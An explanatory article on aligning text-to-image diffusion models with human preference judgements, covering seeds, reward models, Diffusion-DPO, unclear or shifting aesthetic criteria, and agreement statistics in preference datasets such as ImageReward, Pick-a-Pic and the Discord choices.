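# Steering image generators with human judgements when the criterion is unclear

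## What does it mean to steer an image generator with human judgements?

A text-to-image generator turns a short written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns from a very large collection of captioned images, and its training only requires it to produce similar pictures. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective need not match what people want from a picture. Developers therefore often ask people to judge generated images by comparing them, rating them or picking the ones they like, and use the answers to guide the model. Often nobody gives these judges a criterion, meaning a standard for what makes one image better than another. It is not obvious that such answers can move a generator in a direction the judges would recognise as their own.

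Suppose a user wants a picture of a lighthouse at dusk. She types the prompt, gets four images and picks the most pleasing one, though she couldn't say what she means by "pleasing". The tool uses her choice to produce four more, and she picks again. Twenty rounds later, she is confident that the images have improved.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 users from a channel on the chat service Discord, where a program answered each prompt with several images, nearly always four. Users sent a favourite back with the prompt, and the program returned refined versions. On Midjourney, a commercial image service, users also get four images and can ask for one of them in higher resolution. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human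 Preferences*, describe how those enlarged images end up in JourneyDB, a public dataset that can be used to train later models. Choosing a favourite on Discord therefore brought the user new images in the same session from a generator that had not been retrained, while choosing one on Midjourney may affect generators trained later.

### From noise to picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe one process that gradually turns an image into noise and a reverse process, which the model has to learn, that turns noise back into an image. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real image, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy image and its caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. It covers every level of noise,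 from light grain to pure static.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network takes this noise and the prompt as inputs and estimates how much of the image is noise. The program removes a little of that noise and passes the result back to the network. Wu and colleagues used 50 such steps per image. Broad shapes settle before fine detail. An extra term, known as guidance, can push every step further towards the prompt. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image and convert it to pixels only at the end.

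The static comes from a formula that turns a starting number, called the sampling seed, into random-looking numbers. Each image is generated from this noise, and if no later step is random, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, relied on this to change one thing at a time. A new seed produced a different picture, but when they kept the noise fixed and changed only the number word in the prompt, most of the layout stayed the same.

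Some seeds also suit a given prompt better than others. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants five pictures of tulips and draws five independent samples of noise. Some samples produce a faithful picture even under weak guidance, while others produce pictures that drift away from the prompt even under strong guidance. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, likewise report that changing only the seed can greatly affect composition and visual quality. This matters for the lighthouse example because the images that a user chose between in the Discord data shared every setting except the seed. The user was therefore choosing between samples of noise, whether or not she knew it.

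*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image models and found that an exact rerun reproduced each image bit for bit. But most configurations gave a different image when the same prompt and seed were run in a batch with other requests or on another type of graphics card. Anyone who compares two models seed by seed therefore has to run both in the same setup.

### Four routes from a judgement to a different picture

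A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds to any noise and prompt. Human judgements can affect the output without changing the weights, as when they are used to pick the best samples. Fine-tuning on chosen images, training against a reward model and Diffusion-DPO all change the weights.

Keeping the best samples means generating several images and throwing most of them away. A person or an automatic scorer can do the selecting. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows images that a scorer picked from 64 attempts at the same prompt. The method is simple, but it takes extra computing time for every picture. Its effect is also limited. A result in Ferbach and colleagues implies that selecting one image out of K can multiply the chance of any particular image by at most K. With four candidates, a kind of picture that the generator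 produces once in a thousand tries can make up at most four in a thousand of the picks, however strongly the judge prefers it.

Developers can also fine-tune the model on the picks, which means continuing its ordinary noise-prediction training on the chosen images. This training doesn't use the rejected images, so the model gets no direct information about what the judge disliked. Ferbach and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of generating images from the latest model, collecting picks and retraining. If the model could fit its data perfectly, each round would build into the weights exactly the shift that selection alone had produced, and the next round would select from there. The ceiling of K would then multiply across rounds, so five rounds with four candidates would allow a factor of up to 4⁵, or 1,024. If the judge's taste stays fixed, the average score of the images rises from round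 to round, but the images become less diverse, and in the limit only the top-scoring ones remain. Mixing other data back in at each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it started.

In practice the data are seldom so pure. Wu and colleagues first trained a classifier on the Discord choices, then used it to sort a much larger set of generated images. They fine-tuned the model on 37,572 images classified as preferred and 21,108 classified as not preferred, adding the words "Weird image." to the start of the captions for the second group. At generation time they gave the model the same words as something to steer away from, so the rejected images contributed too. They kept the original weights frozen and trained a small set of additions to them, a common way to save resources called LoRA. This still counts as changing the model, since the additions can be merged into the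 weights afterwards.

Training against a reward model takes the classifier idea further. A reward model gives any image a score for a given prompt. To train one, developers need a link between scores, which nobody can observe, and choices, which they can record. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

A and B are two images for the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. For a choice among several images, the chance of picking a given image is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the candidates. If one of four lighthouse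 images scores 1 higher than each of the other three, the judge should pick it about 48% of the time. The model gives each image the same score for every judge, which is a strong assumption when the judges share no standard.

The scores are then fitted to make the recorded choices probable. Xu and colleagues had judges rank four to nine images for each prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. They trained a network so that the preferred image in each pair tended to score higher than the other.

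With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the generator to score well. They usually do not want it to chase the score at any cost, since the reward model is only an approximation of the judges. Hence a penalty for leaving the base model, the generator as it was before any feedback. The aim becomes to maximise

average of r(x) − β · KL(p, p_base)

where x is an image, r(x) is its score, p is the probability distribution of images from the tuned generator for a given prompt, and p_base is the same for the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second and equals zero when they are identical. The positive number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

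p(x) is proportional to p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

"Proportional" means that the probabilities are divided by a constant, usually written Z, so that they add up to one. The ideal tuned generator multiplies each image's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the base model is equally likely to make lighthouses A and B, and A scores higher by 1. With β = 1, the tuned generator makes A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.2 the ratio is about 148, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so B almost never appears. If p_base(x) is zero, so is p(x). This kind of feedback can therefore only reweight what the base model can already produce, even if a judge would love something outside that range.

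The same expression describes the picking and retraining above. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of retraining on picks, with very many candidates in each round, lead to the penalised optimum with β = 1/t, so each further round weakens the penalty. Someone who only clicks on her favourite, and never sees a score, is therefore doing a form of reward optimisation.

Real training only approximates the formula, and some methods leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues sort the methods into families. Some treat each denoising step as a decision and use reinforcement learning to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. Others rely on many reward models being neural networks, which lets a program calculate how a small change in the generator's weights would alter the score. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, is one of these. They found that final quality became identifiable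 after about 30 of 40 denoising steps, so ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there in one jump, scores it and adjusts the weights. The familiar danger is reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while people like the images less.

Diffusion-DPO removes the separate reward model and fine-tunes on preference pairs directly. (A preference pair is two images for the same prompt with a record of which one a judge preferred.) The idea comes from a paper on language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it consists in reading the optimum backwards. If the ideal generator satisfies the formula above, one can solve for the score:

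r(x) = β · log(p(x)/p_base(x)) + β · log Z

Apart from a constant, an image's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned generator makes it than the base model did. Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a winner w and a loser l. Both images belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = sigmoid(β · log(p(w)/p_base(w)) − β · log(p(l)/p_base(l)))

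Every term on the right-hand side concerns the generator, so developers can adjust its weights until the recorded choices become probable, without using a reward model.

Nobody can calculate p(w) for a diffusion model, because that would mean summing over the very many denoising paths that lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues, who devised Diffusion-DPO, avoided this sum with two approximations, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and Liu and colleagues both describe. Diffusion-DPO replaces the loss over whole paths with an upper bound that involves one denoising step at a time. It also adds noise directly to w instead of working out which noisy images the generator would have passed through on its way there. Ordinary noise-prediction errors then take the place of the intractable probabilities.

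A single training step goes as follows. The program takes a preference pair, chooses a noise level at random and adds noise to both images. The model in training and a frozen copy of the base model each predict the noise. Write E(w) and E_base(w) for their squared errors on the winner, and E(l) and E_base(l) for those on the loser. In the version that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give, slightly condensed, the loss is

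−log sigmoid(−c · [(E(w) − E_base(w)) − (E(l) − E_base(l))])

where the positive number c collects β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets the bracket as the improvement over the base model on the preferred image relative to the other one. The loss falls as that relative improvement grows. Since only the gap counts, the loss can also fall when the model gets worse at both images, provided it gets worse faster at the loser.

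In theory, Diffusion-DPO and penalised reward training have the same optimal generator. *FestDPO* (2026) repeats the derivation and finds the same optimum for both, assuming that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match as conditional, as its title indicates. With a finite set of pairs and the approximations above, the two methods are not guaranteed to produce the same generator.

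### Three claims about a change

All four routes lead to different pictures on the screen. Someone who then reports that the feedback "worked" may be making any of these claims:

1. The outputs changed.
2. They changed because of what the judges chose.
3. They changed in a direction that the judges endorse on new images.

Meaningful steering needs all three.

The first is easy to achieve. Fine-tuning on almost anything alters the weights, so the pictures will differ in a same-seed comparison, which sets two models' images from the same prompt and the same starting noise side by side. This comparison rules out starting noise as the source of the difference, but not accidents of training. Training also uses random numbers, for the order of the data and the noise that the program adds, and a training seed fixes those numbers. Two runs on exactly the same picks with different training seeds generally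 produce somewhat different generators.

The second claim is about cause, so it involves a comparison with what the same procedure would have produced from different choices. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained their model on generated images together with about 200,000 real photographs and artworks that they had filtered with an automatic aesthetic score. The real images alone could have made the generator's pictures more pleasing. The judges would then like the new images, and the third claim would hold, even though their choices had contributed nothing. To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained another model for the same number of steps on only the real images and compared its pictures with those of the fully adapted model.

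The third claim fails in a different way. Suppose most of the lighthouses our judge liked had orange skies, because orange skies are common at dusk, but she was responding to the composition. Training on her picks makes orange more frequent. Her choices caused that change, since it would not have happened if she had chosen differently. But when she asks for a kitchen and gets an orange one, she does not want it. This is the reason for the words "on new images". She has already approved of the pictures she picked, so they are weak evidence of whether the generator has moved closer to her preferences. The test is whether she prefers the tuned generator's output for prompts and seeds not used in training, when she does not know which model made which image.

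The tool may never have retrained anything during her twenty rounds, as on Discord. Each round gave her four images, made from new seeds or as variations on her last pick, and she kept the best one. If pleasingness follows a normal curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so her picks will look clearly better than a typical image from the first round. But the generator has not changed, so the next person to ask for a lighthouse will get the kind of images she got at the start.

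Perhaps the tool did fine-tune the generator on her picks. A same-seed comparison would then confirm that the generator has changed. But the same amount of fine-tuning on random four-way picks would also have changed it, possibly in a way she would have noticed and approved of. She cannot tell whether her judgements made the difference, because she has only seen the results of using her own picks.

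Her taste may also have changed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which users pick one of K images, the generator retrains on the picks, and the users' preferences shift a little towards what the generator now produces. When taste is fixed, as in Ferbach and colleagues, the loop ends at the images that the judge scores highest among those the base model could make. When taste drifts, the generator and the judge can settle together on any single image if both start close enough to it. Including a large enough share of outside data in each round removes this dependence on the starting point. These theorems describe a simplified world, and the evidence that Wei and colleagues cite for drifting preferences comes largely from writing assistants. Still, the possibility complicates the third claim, because after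 twenty rounds of orange lighthouses our judge may sincerely endorse them, and her word alone will not show whether the generator adapted to her taste or her taste adapted to its images. It would help to have her compare some of the images before the rounds begin, or to show early and late images in mixed order to somebody who has not sat through the rounds, although that person's taste may differ from hers.

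## In what ways can the criterion be unclear?

The judge who picked the most pleasing lighthouse could not say what she meant by "pleasing", and it would be easy to conclude that she had no criterion. But a record of her clicks might look much the same in several quite different situations:

- The question was vague, so she had to decide for herself what "better" was about.
- She cared about several qualities and had no fixed weights for trading them off.
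- She had a stable standard, but other judges whose picks went into the same dataset had different ones.
- Her standard shifted during the twenty rounds.
- She had no preference between the images and clicked at random.

Only a judge who clicks at random has no criterion. The other situations need different remedies, and researchers can often tell them apart by showing judges some images again or by changing the question.

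### An unstated criterion is still a criterion

A judge may apply a criterion without being able to describe it. Researchers can look for such a criterion by checking whether the judge's choices are consistent with one another. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes such a check on written text. Five people each compared 170 pairs of short replies to a claim. For each person, the researchers ranked the replies by wins minus losses, and found that 83–89% of that person's choices agreed with the ranking. Because the ranking was built from those same choices, even random clicks would agree with it well over half the time. The researchers therefore compared the results with a baseline from randomly permuted answers. The real choices were significantly more consistent in 34 of 45 combinations of person, claim and quality.

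People may also find it easier to compare images than to score them when a quality is hard to define. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed more when they compared images in pairs than when they scored each one. The gain was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colouring.

The philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argued that some standards cannot be turned into rules. His examples were words like "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", which take some taste or sensitivity to apply. Anything with four equal sides and four right angles is square. "Intelligent" is looser, but nobody can deny that someone who can do enough of the relevant things is intelligent. Sibley held that aesthetic words lack even these loose conditions. A vase may be pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled, but no such description, however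 full, forces anyone to agree that it is delicate. It may be insipid instead, since pale colours and slender lines are typical of both delicate and insipid things. A description can only rule a word out. For example, a painting whose colours are all pale pastels cannot be garish.

On Sibley's account, the vase is delicate because of its colours and curves, and a good critic can often point to the ones responsible. But he denied that any rule leads from those features to the verdict. If he was right, an instruction to use pale colours and thin lines may well produce insipid vases, while examples of delicate ones could still convey what the judge wants. However, Sibley was writing about the ability to notice qualities and expressly set personal liking aside, whereas someone who clicks on a favourite image may be expressing either a quality they noticed or a personal liking.

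A reward model that reliably predicted which vases people call delicate would be a serious objection to this claim, because it would compute the answer from pixels alone, which looks very much like following a rule. Sibley could reply that nobody has to accept the model's score over what they see themselves. His view still limits how people can use evaluative words. Kai-Uwe Hoffmann finds many rules in Sibley's own account of terms that both describe and evaluate. For example, the quality such a term names must depend on at least one other property, and people must be able to perceive the quality themselves instead of taking someone else's word for it. But these rules concern what makes a judgement correct, and they don't let someone work out from a description alone whether a vase is delicate.

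David Hume (1757), in *Of the Standard of Taste*, argued that one verdict can be better than another even when no rule settles the matter. He used a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume compared the general rules of art to this key, since they make it possible to prove who judged well. But the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel. Likewise, he thought, one person's judgement of writing would be better than another's even if nobody had ever reduced good writing to principles, though it would be harder to silence the bad critic.

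The two men gave different reports and were both right. Similarly, two judges might dislike the same generated portrait, one because the hand looks odd and the other because the light does. Both may be responding to real faults that neither could name.

Hume is often accused of circularity. His standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, good sense and no prejudice. If people can only recognise good critics by their approval of good art, the standard doesn't help anyone find either. The key partly answers this objection, because it proves that the men could detect leather and iron, and that proof doesn't depend on which wine is best. Researchers could similarly plant small faults in images and see which judges notice them. But being good at noticing faults doesn't make a judge's preference for muted colours more correct.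 And if a generator only has to please the person using it, there may be no need to rank her taste against anyone else's.

### A vague question

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on top of a blue sphere". One image is dull but correct, while the other is beautifully lit but shows the cube next to the sphere. If judges are asked "Which is better?", they could take it to mean which image follows the prompt or which is nicer to look at. Two judges with identical tastes may therefore choose different images because they interpreted the question differently.

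Researchers can test whether the question caused a split between judges by asking again with narrower wording. If the judges split on "which is better?" but agree on which image matches the prompt and which they would rather look at, the question caused the split. Replacing "better" with a more specific word of praise may not be enough. Hume observed that everyone applauds elegance in writing, but that this agreement vanishes when critics judge particular works.

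In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), judges checked the objects, counts, colours and positions in each image against the prompt. The researchers told them not to prefer an image for being more realistic or attractive unless the prompt required it. Such strict instructions are feasible when the criterion is faithfulness to a prompt. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) gave judges much looser instructions for assessing originality. The researchers suggested a few questions to consider, such as whether the judges had ever seen or imagined a painting like this before, and said there were no right or wrong answers. These judges knew which quality to look for, but had to decide for themselves what counted as original.

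### Several qualities without fixed weights

A question can be clear and still hard to answer. A judge asked which of two portraits she would print may have to choose between one with lovely light and a six-fingered hand and one with flat light and a normal hand. You can recognise this case because she chooses firmly when two portraits differ only in their light or only in their hands, but wavers when the two qualities conflict. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports something similar for screen designs. Some people switched their choice on contested pairs when they saw the same or a similar pair again. The researchers suggest that a person may look at layout one moment and colour the next. The relevant qualities can also change with the prompt, so deciding what to compare is part of the task, as *DyCoRM* (2026) emphasises.

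Even a definite way of weighing qualities can produce choices that no score explains. Suppose a judge always prefers the image that wins on more of three qualities, and three portraits rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A | B | C |
| Hands | B | C | A |
| Composition | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge prefers image A to B for its light and composition, B to C for its light and hands, and C to A for its hands and composition. Her choices form a cycle, even though she follows an exact rule, which is to pick the image that is better on two of the three qualities. The Bradley–Terry model gives each image a single score, so it cannot give all three choices a probability above one half. If the cycle recurs when she sees the pairs again, it is a sign that she is combining several qualities.

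Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons have any rational basis. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* starts from Sibley's thesis and concludes that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, even between very similar works. Even if that is right, a judge could consistently prefer good light to good hands without any justification, and a model could learn from that preference.

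Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, investigated which qualities go into an overall verdict. They used open image generators to make pairs of images from a standard set of prompts, and asked more than 40 AI researchers to judge about 30 each. For every pair, the judge gave an overall rating and a rating for each of six attributes, on a five-step scale from one image being significantly better to the other being so. The attributes were:

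- aesthetics
- style, including colour
- anatomy, meaning no deformed or missing parts
- artifacts, such as stray sparkles or unfinished patches
- composition, meaning the number and position of things in the prompt
- object adherence, meaning whether the things in the prompt are there

The judges' overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Composition correlated strongly with object adherence, while the correlations between aesthetics and style and between anatomy and artifacts were weaker. Although aesthetics was closely tied to the overall ratings, the instructions explained "aesthetic" only as "aesthetically better", which doesn't define it.

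Parthasarathy and colleagues put the same questions to language models that accept images. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.46, close to the 0.50 of a reward model called PickScore. But its ratings of the six attributes barely correlated with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings were closely linked to object adherence, the only attribute that wasn't strongly linked to the judges' verdicts.

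Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that language models have not learned how people relate these attributes, but GPT-4o's result could also mean that it separates the attributes more cleanly than people do. The rating format could also explain some of the difference. The judges saw the rating options together beneath the images, so a general liking for one picture could influence every answer, whereas the prompt for the language models asked about one attribute at a time. Random errors in the models' ratings would also weaken the correlations. Since only one judge rated each pair, it is hard to separate a shared human pattern from the habits of individual judges.

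Another test used artificial images and asked about one attribute at a time. A human evaluator correctly judged whether a rendered body was anatomically possible 78% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 52%, where guessing would give 50%, and tended to reject dynamic poses such as kicking a ball. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. People can evidently judge anatomy separately when asked only about it, even though their anatomy ratings tend to follow their overall verdicts.

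These correlations don't show how much good lighting a judge would give up for a normal hand. A better generator may improve both, so the two rarely conflict in ordinary pairs. To measure the trade-off, researchers need pairs in which one image has better lighting and the other has better hands.

### Different standards that stay put

For the prompt "an image of happiness", one judge may always pick sunlit family photographs and another abstract paintings in yellow. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tried this prompt with several types of simulated user, all starting from the same images. After five rounds, some types had images with distinct styles or content. Because the users were simulated, this illustrates how different tastes could lead to different images but doesn't show that real people's tastes do.

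In this case, each judge gives the same answers when she sees the pairs again, and her choices on some pairs help predict her choices on others, but the judges keep disagreeing with each other. Measuring how often this happens requires a record of who made each choice. If half the judges firmly prefer the photograph and half firmly prefer the painting, the pooled result is 50%, the same as if nobody had a preference.

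### A standard that shifts during the work

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's standards while they grade outputs. They observed nine developers building automatic checks for the output of a language model, which had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The developers graded the model's answers as good or bad and thought aloud as they worked, for up to 40 minutes.

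Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Several developers realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades. But one twice gave a bad grade to an answer that did not seem bad, to be consistent with previous grades, which would make that person's criterion look more stable than it was.

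Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. The developers might have settled on fixed criteria with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs people had seen. A new model that made new kinds of mistake could change the criteria again. The study covered only nine experienced developers in one short session, which is too little evidence to show whether their criteria would eventually have stopped changing.

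This finding comes from text, and there is less evidence for images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one judge rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most changes were small. After inspecting the inconsistent cases, the researchers attributed them to the judge becoming more sensitive to errors in what the images depicted, not to ambiguity in the images. The result comes from only one person, but it fits Hume's view that practice sharpens taste. He thought an unpractised person can at most call a whole work beautiful or ugly, and learns with experience to distinguish its particular merits and defects.

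A criterion can also become more detailed without changing direction. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a tool that refines a prompt by having people choose between visual options. One participant settled the general look and composition early, then added materials and details, making the final prompt eight times as detailed as the original. Over longer periods, tastes themselves may change. *PrefGen* (2025) shows a user whose preferred colours and tones changed gradually. It treats a long history as a series of shorter, fairly stable periods.

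The images a judge sees may also narrow the criterion. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some of people's earlier concerns became less prominent while they reviewed a language model's outputs, perhaps because the outputs made other criteria seem more relevant. If every lighthouse image has an orange sky, the judge can't use the sky's colour to choose between them and may stop thinking about it.

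Researchers can detect a shift by mixing old items into later work. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with some control ideas appearing in both. The researchers subtracted the change in each person's control ratings from that person's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. A similar check for images could repeat some early pairs near the end of a session. If people's choices mostly change in one direction, say from the more colourful image to the more faithful one, the standard has probably shifted. Changes in both directions suggest wavering or indifference.

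### No preference at all

A judge may have no preference between two images of a lighthouse that differ only in the shape of a cloud, but the tool still requires her to pick one. If the same pair comes up again with the sides swapped, she will choose the same image about half the time. A judge who has no preference but habitually clicks on the left will instead choose the other image whenever the sides are swapped.

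A judge can pick each of two images 50% of the time because they are nearly identical, like two pictures of the same lighthouse, or because each has a different strength, like a portrait with good light and another with good hands. A small improvement to one image helps to distinguish these cases. If the judge is indifferent between the lighthouses, making one slightly sharper should be enough for her to prefer it, but if she is torn between the portraits, slightly better light in one probably won't decide her choice.

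When judges have to pick a winner, their choices don't show whether they had a preference. A tie option can reveal some of the cases where they had none. For *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two judges compared 350 pairs of pictures made by text-only language models. They agreed on 247 pairs, and 121 of those were ties. Without the tie option, almost half of the pairs they agreed on would have been recorded with a preference that neither judge had expressed. However, a tie meant that both pictures were valid or that neither was, so a judge could still have slightly preferred one.

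### Which cases can more judgements cure?

More judgements help most when a judge has a stable standard that she can't put into words, because each new pair of images gives more information about what she would choose. This also works if she trades qualities off in a consistent way, as long as some pairs force her to choose between them and the model can represent how she combines them. If the weight she gives each quality varies, more pairs will only show her average preference. It may then be better to ask about qualities such as light and hands separately and decide openly how much each should count.

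When judges have stable standards that differ, developers need enough judgements from each person to learn what that person likes. More judgements from an anonymous crowd only make the estimate of the average more precise. Even if developers knew everyone's taste completely, they would still have to decide whose taste the generator should follow.

The question "which is better?" is vague because some judges may consider how well the image matches the prompt, while others consider how it looks. Collecting more answers would not show which judges did which, so the question needs to be reworded.

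If a judge's standard has shifted, further rounds can make the data worse by mixing answers given under the old and new standards. A judge who has learned to see faults should probably redo her early comparisons, but if she has merely got used to orange skies, her early picks may be better evidence of what she wanted. Repeating pairs can show that her choices have changed, but developers still have to find out why before deciding which answers to keep.

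When a judge clicks at random on a pair, the clicks do not show which image is better. At most, a developer can learn that the difference does not matter to the judge, and a tie button records that directly. More pairs of near-identical lighthouse images would only add noise, although pairs that differ more might reveal a preference.

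## How far do people agree with each other and with themselves?

How much a percentage agreement shows depends on how often people would agree by chance. If two people judge the same 100 pairs of lighthouse images and make the same choice on 68 of them, they agree 68% of the time, compared with about 50% if both had flipped coins. But suppose they instead judged whether each of 100 single images contained a fault, and each answered "no fault" 80% of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the images, so 68% agreement would be no evidence of a shared standard.

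Chance-corrected coefficients take this into account. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the pairs, alpha is about 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. For the faults, it is 1 − 0.32/0.32 = 0. Alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and negative when they disagree more often than chance would predict. It works with any number of judges and with missing answers. On a rating scale, researchers can also give a disagreement between 1 and 5 more weight than one between 4 and 5.

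Repeat consistency is the share of image pairs on which a judge makes the same choice when she sees the pair again. She needs enough time to forget her first answer, and the two images should swap sides in case she habitually clicks on the left.

### Why agreement and consistency can come apart

Agreement between judges measures how well one person's choices predict another's, while consistency within a judge measures whether she has a stable preference. When agreement is low and consistency is high, the judges have personal tastes, and developers could steer a generator towards any one of them. Low consistency is a more serious problem because a judge who often reverses her own choices gives developers little guidance, whether they are steering the generator for her alone or for a crowd.

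Published agreement rates can look low even when a clear majority prefers one image. Suppose 72% of people prefer image A to image B. Two random people both choose A with probability 0.72² and both choose B with probability 0.28², so they agree about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. A program that sees the images but doesn't know who is judging can match single votes at most 72% of the time, by always answering A, because the other 28% of people chose B.

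The same calculation applies to one person. If a judge gives her settled answer 90% of the time, the probability that she answers the same way twice is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, where 0.1² is the chance that she departs from it both times. The table combines the two calculations for three imaginary groups of judges looking at A and B.

| Group | Same judge repeats her answer | Two judges agree | Best single prediction for everyone | Best prediction for each judge |
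|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% firmly prefer A, 28% firmly prefer B | 100% | 60% | 72% | 100% |
| Everyone picks A with a 72% chance each time | 60% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| As in the first row, but everyone slips 10% of the time | 82% | 56% | 68% | 90% |

Judges agree with each other to the same extent in the first two rows, but only in the first do they have individual tastes that developers could learn. Developers cannot use a dataset with one vote per person to tell these cases apart.

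In real data, the split also differs from pair to pair. For example, people might all agree on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Average agreement would then be 60%, and a predictor that gives the same answer for everyone could be right at most 60% of the time. In general, if average agreement is a, the maximum accuracy of such a predictor lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The maximum equals the upper limit when every pair has the same split.

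### What the preference datasets report

Xu and colleagues had judges rank images for their ImageReward dataset by how well they matched the prompt, how free they were from errors and how harmless they were. The researchers gave written instructions on which quality should usually take priority when these conflicted. For borderline cases, they told judges to consider which image they would prefer to receive from an AI painter, which left the criterion unstated again. Judges could give two images the same rank. The researchers also tested applicants and rejected those whose answers agreed too little with their own and with other applicants' answers.

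On 778 pairs from 40 separate prompts, two of these judges agreed 65.3% of the time, and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. A researcher matched the judges' majority choice on 73.4% of pairs. This may be higher because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and quirks. However, Xu and colleagues also report that a single judge matched the majority 53.9% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because members of a group should match its majority at least as often as they match each other.

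By the formula above, agreement of 65.3% means that the maximum accuracy of a shared predictor is between 65% and 78%. The ImageReward model correctly predicted 65.1% of choices on a different set of prompts, made by judges who agreed relatively well with the researchers. Its accuracy could therefore have been close to the maximum or well below it.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) asked a looser question. Users of their web application wrote their own prompts, saw two images at a time and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. In a pilot, this format gave better agreement than showing two or four images without the option of a tie. The researchers then measured how well outsiders, their own friends and colleagues, could match the users' answers. An outsider scored one point for giving the same answer as the user and half a point if exactly one of them declared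 a tie. The outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Guessing can score above 50% because someone who always answers "tie" gets half a point on every pair with a winner and a full point on every tie.

The Discord users had chosen a favourite, usually from four images. Wu and colleagues found that outsiders picked the same image 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% expected from guessing. Differences in taste probably explain some of the mismatches in both studies, but the outsiders also lacked information. A user might have wanted the lighthouse from her childhood holidays, which outsiders couldn't know from the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk". Wu and colleagues also had several participants judge the same 398 pairs, each with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion. The participants agreed with one another 63.5% of the time.

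The table includes a fourth dataset, HPDv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). The table's last column places each result on a scale from guessing to perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Whose answers are compared | Ties | Agreement | Guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Two trained judges | Allowed in rankings | 65.3% | about 50% | 31% |
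| Discord choices | User and outsider | No | 42.0% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Pick-a-Pic | User and outsider | Allowed, half a point | 68.0% | 56.8% | 26% |
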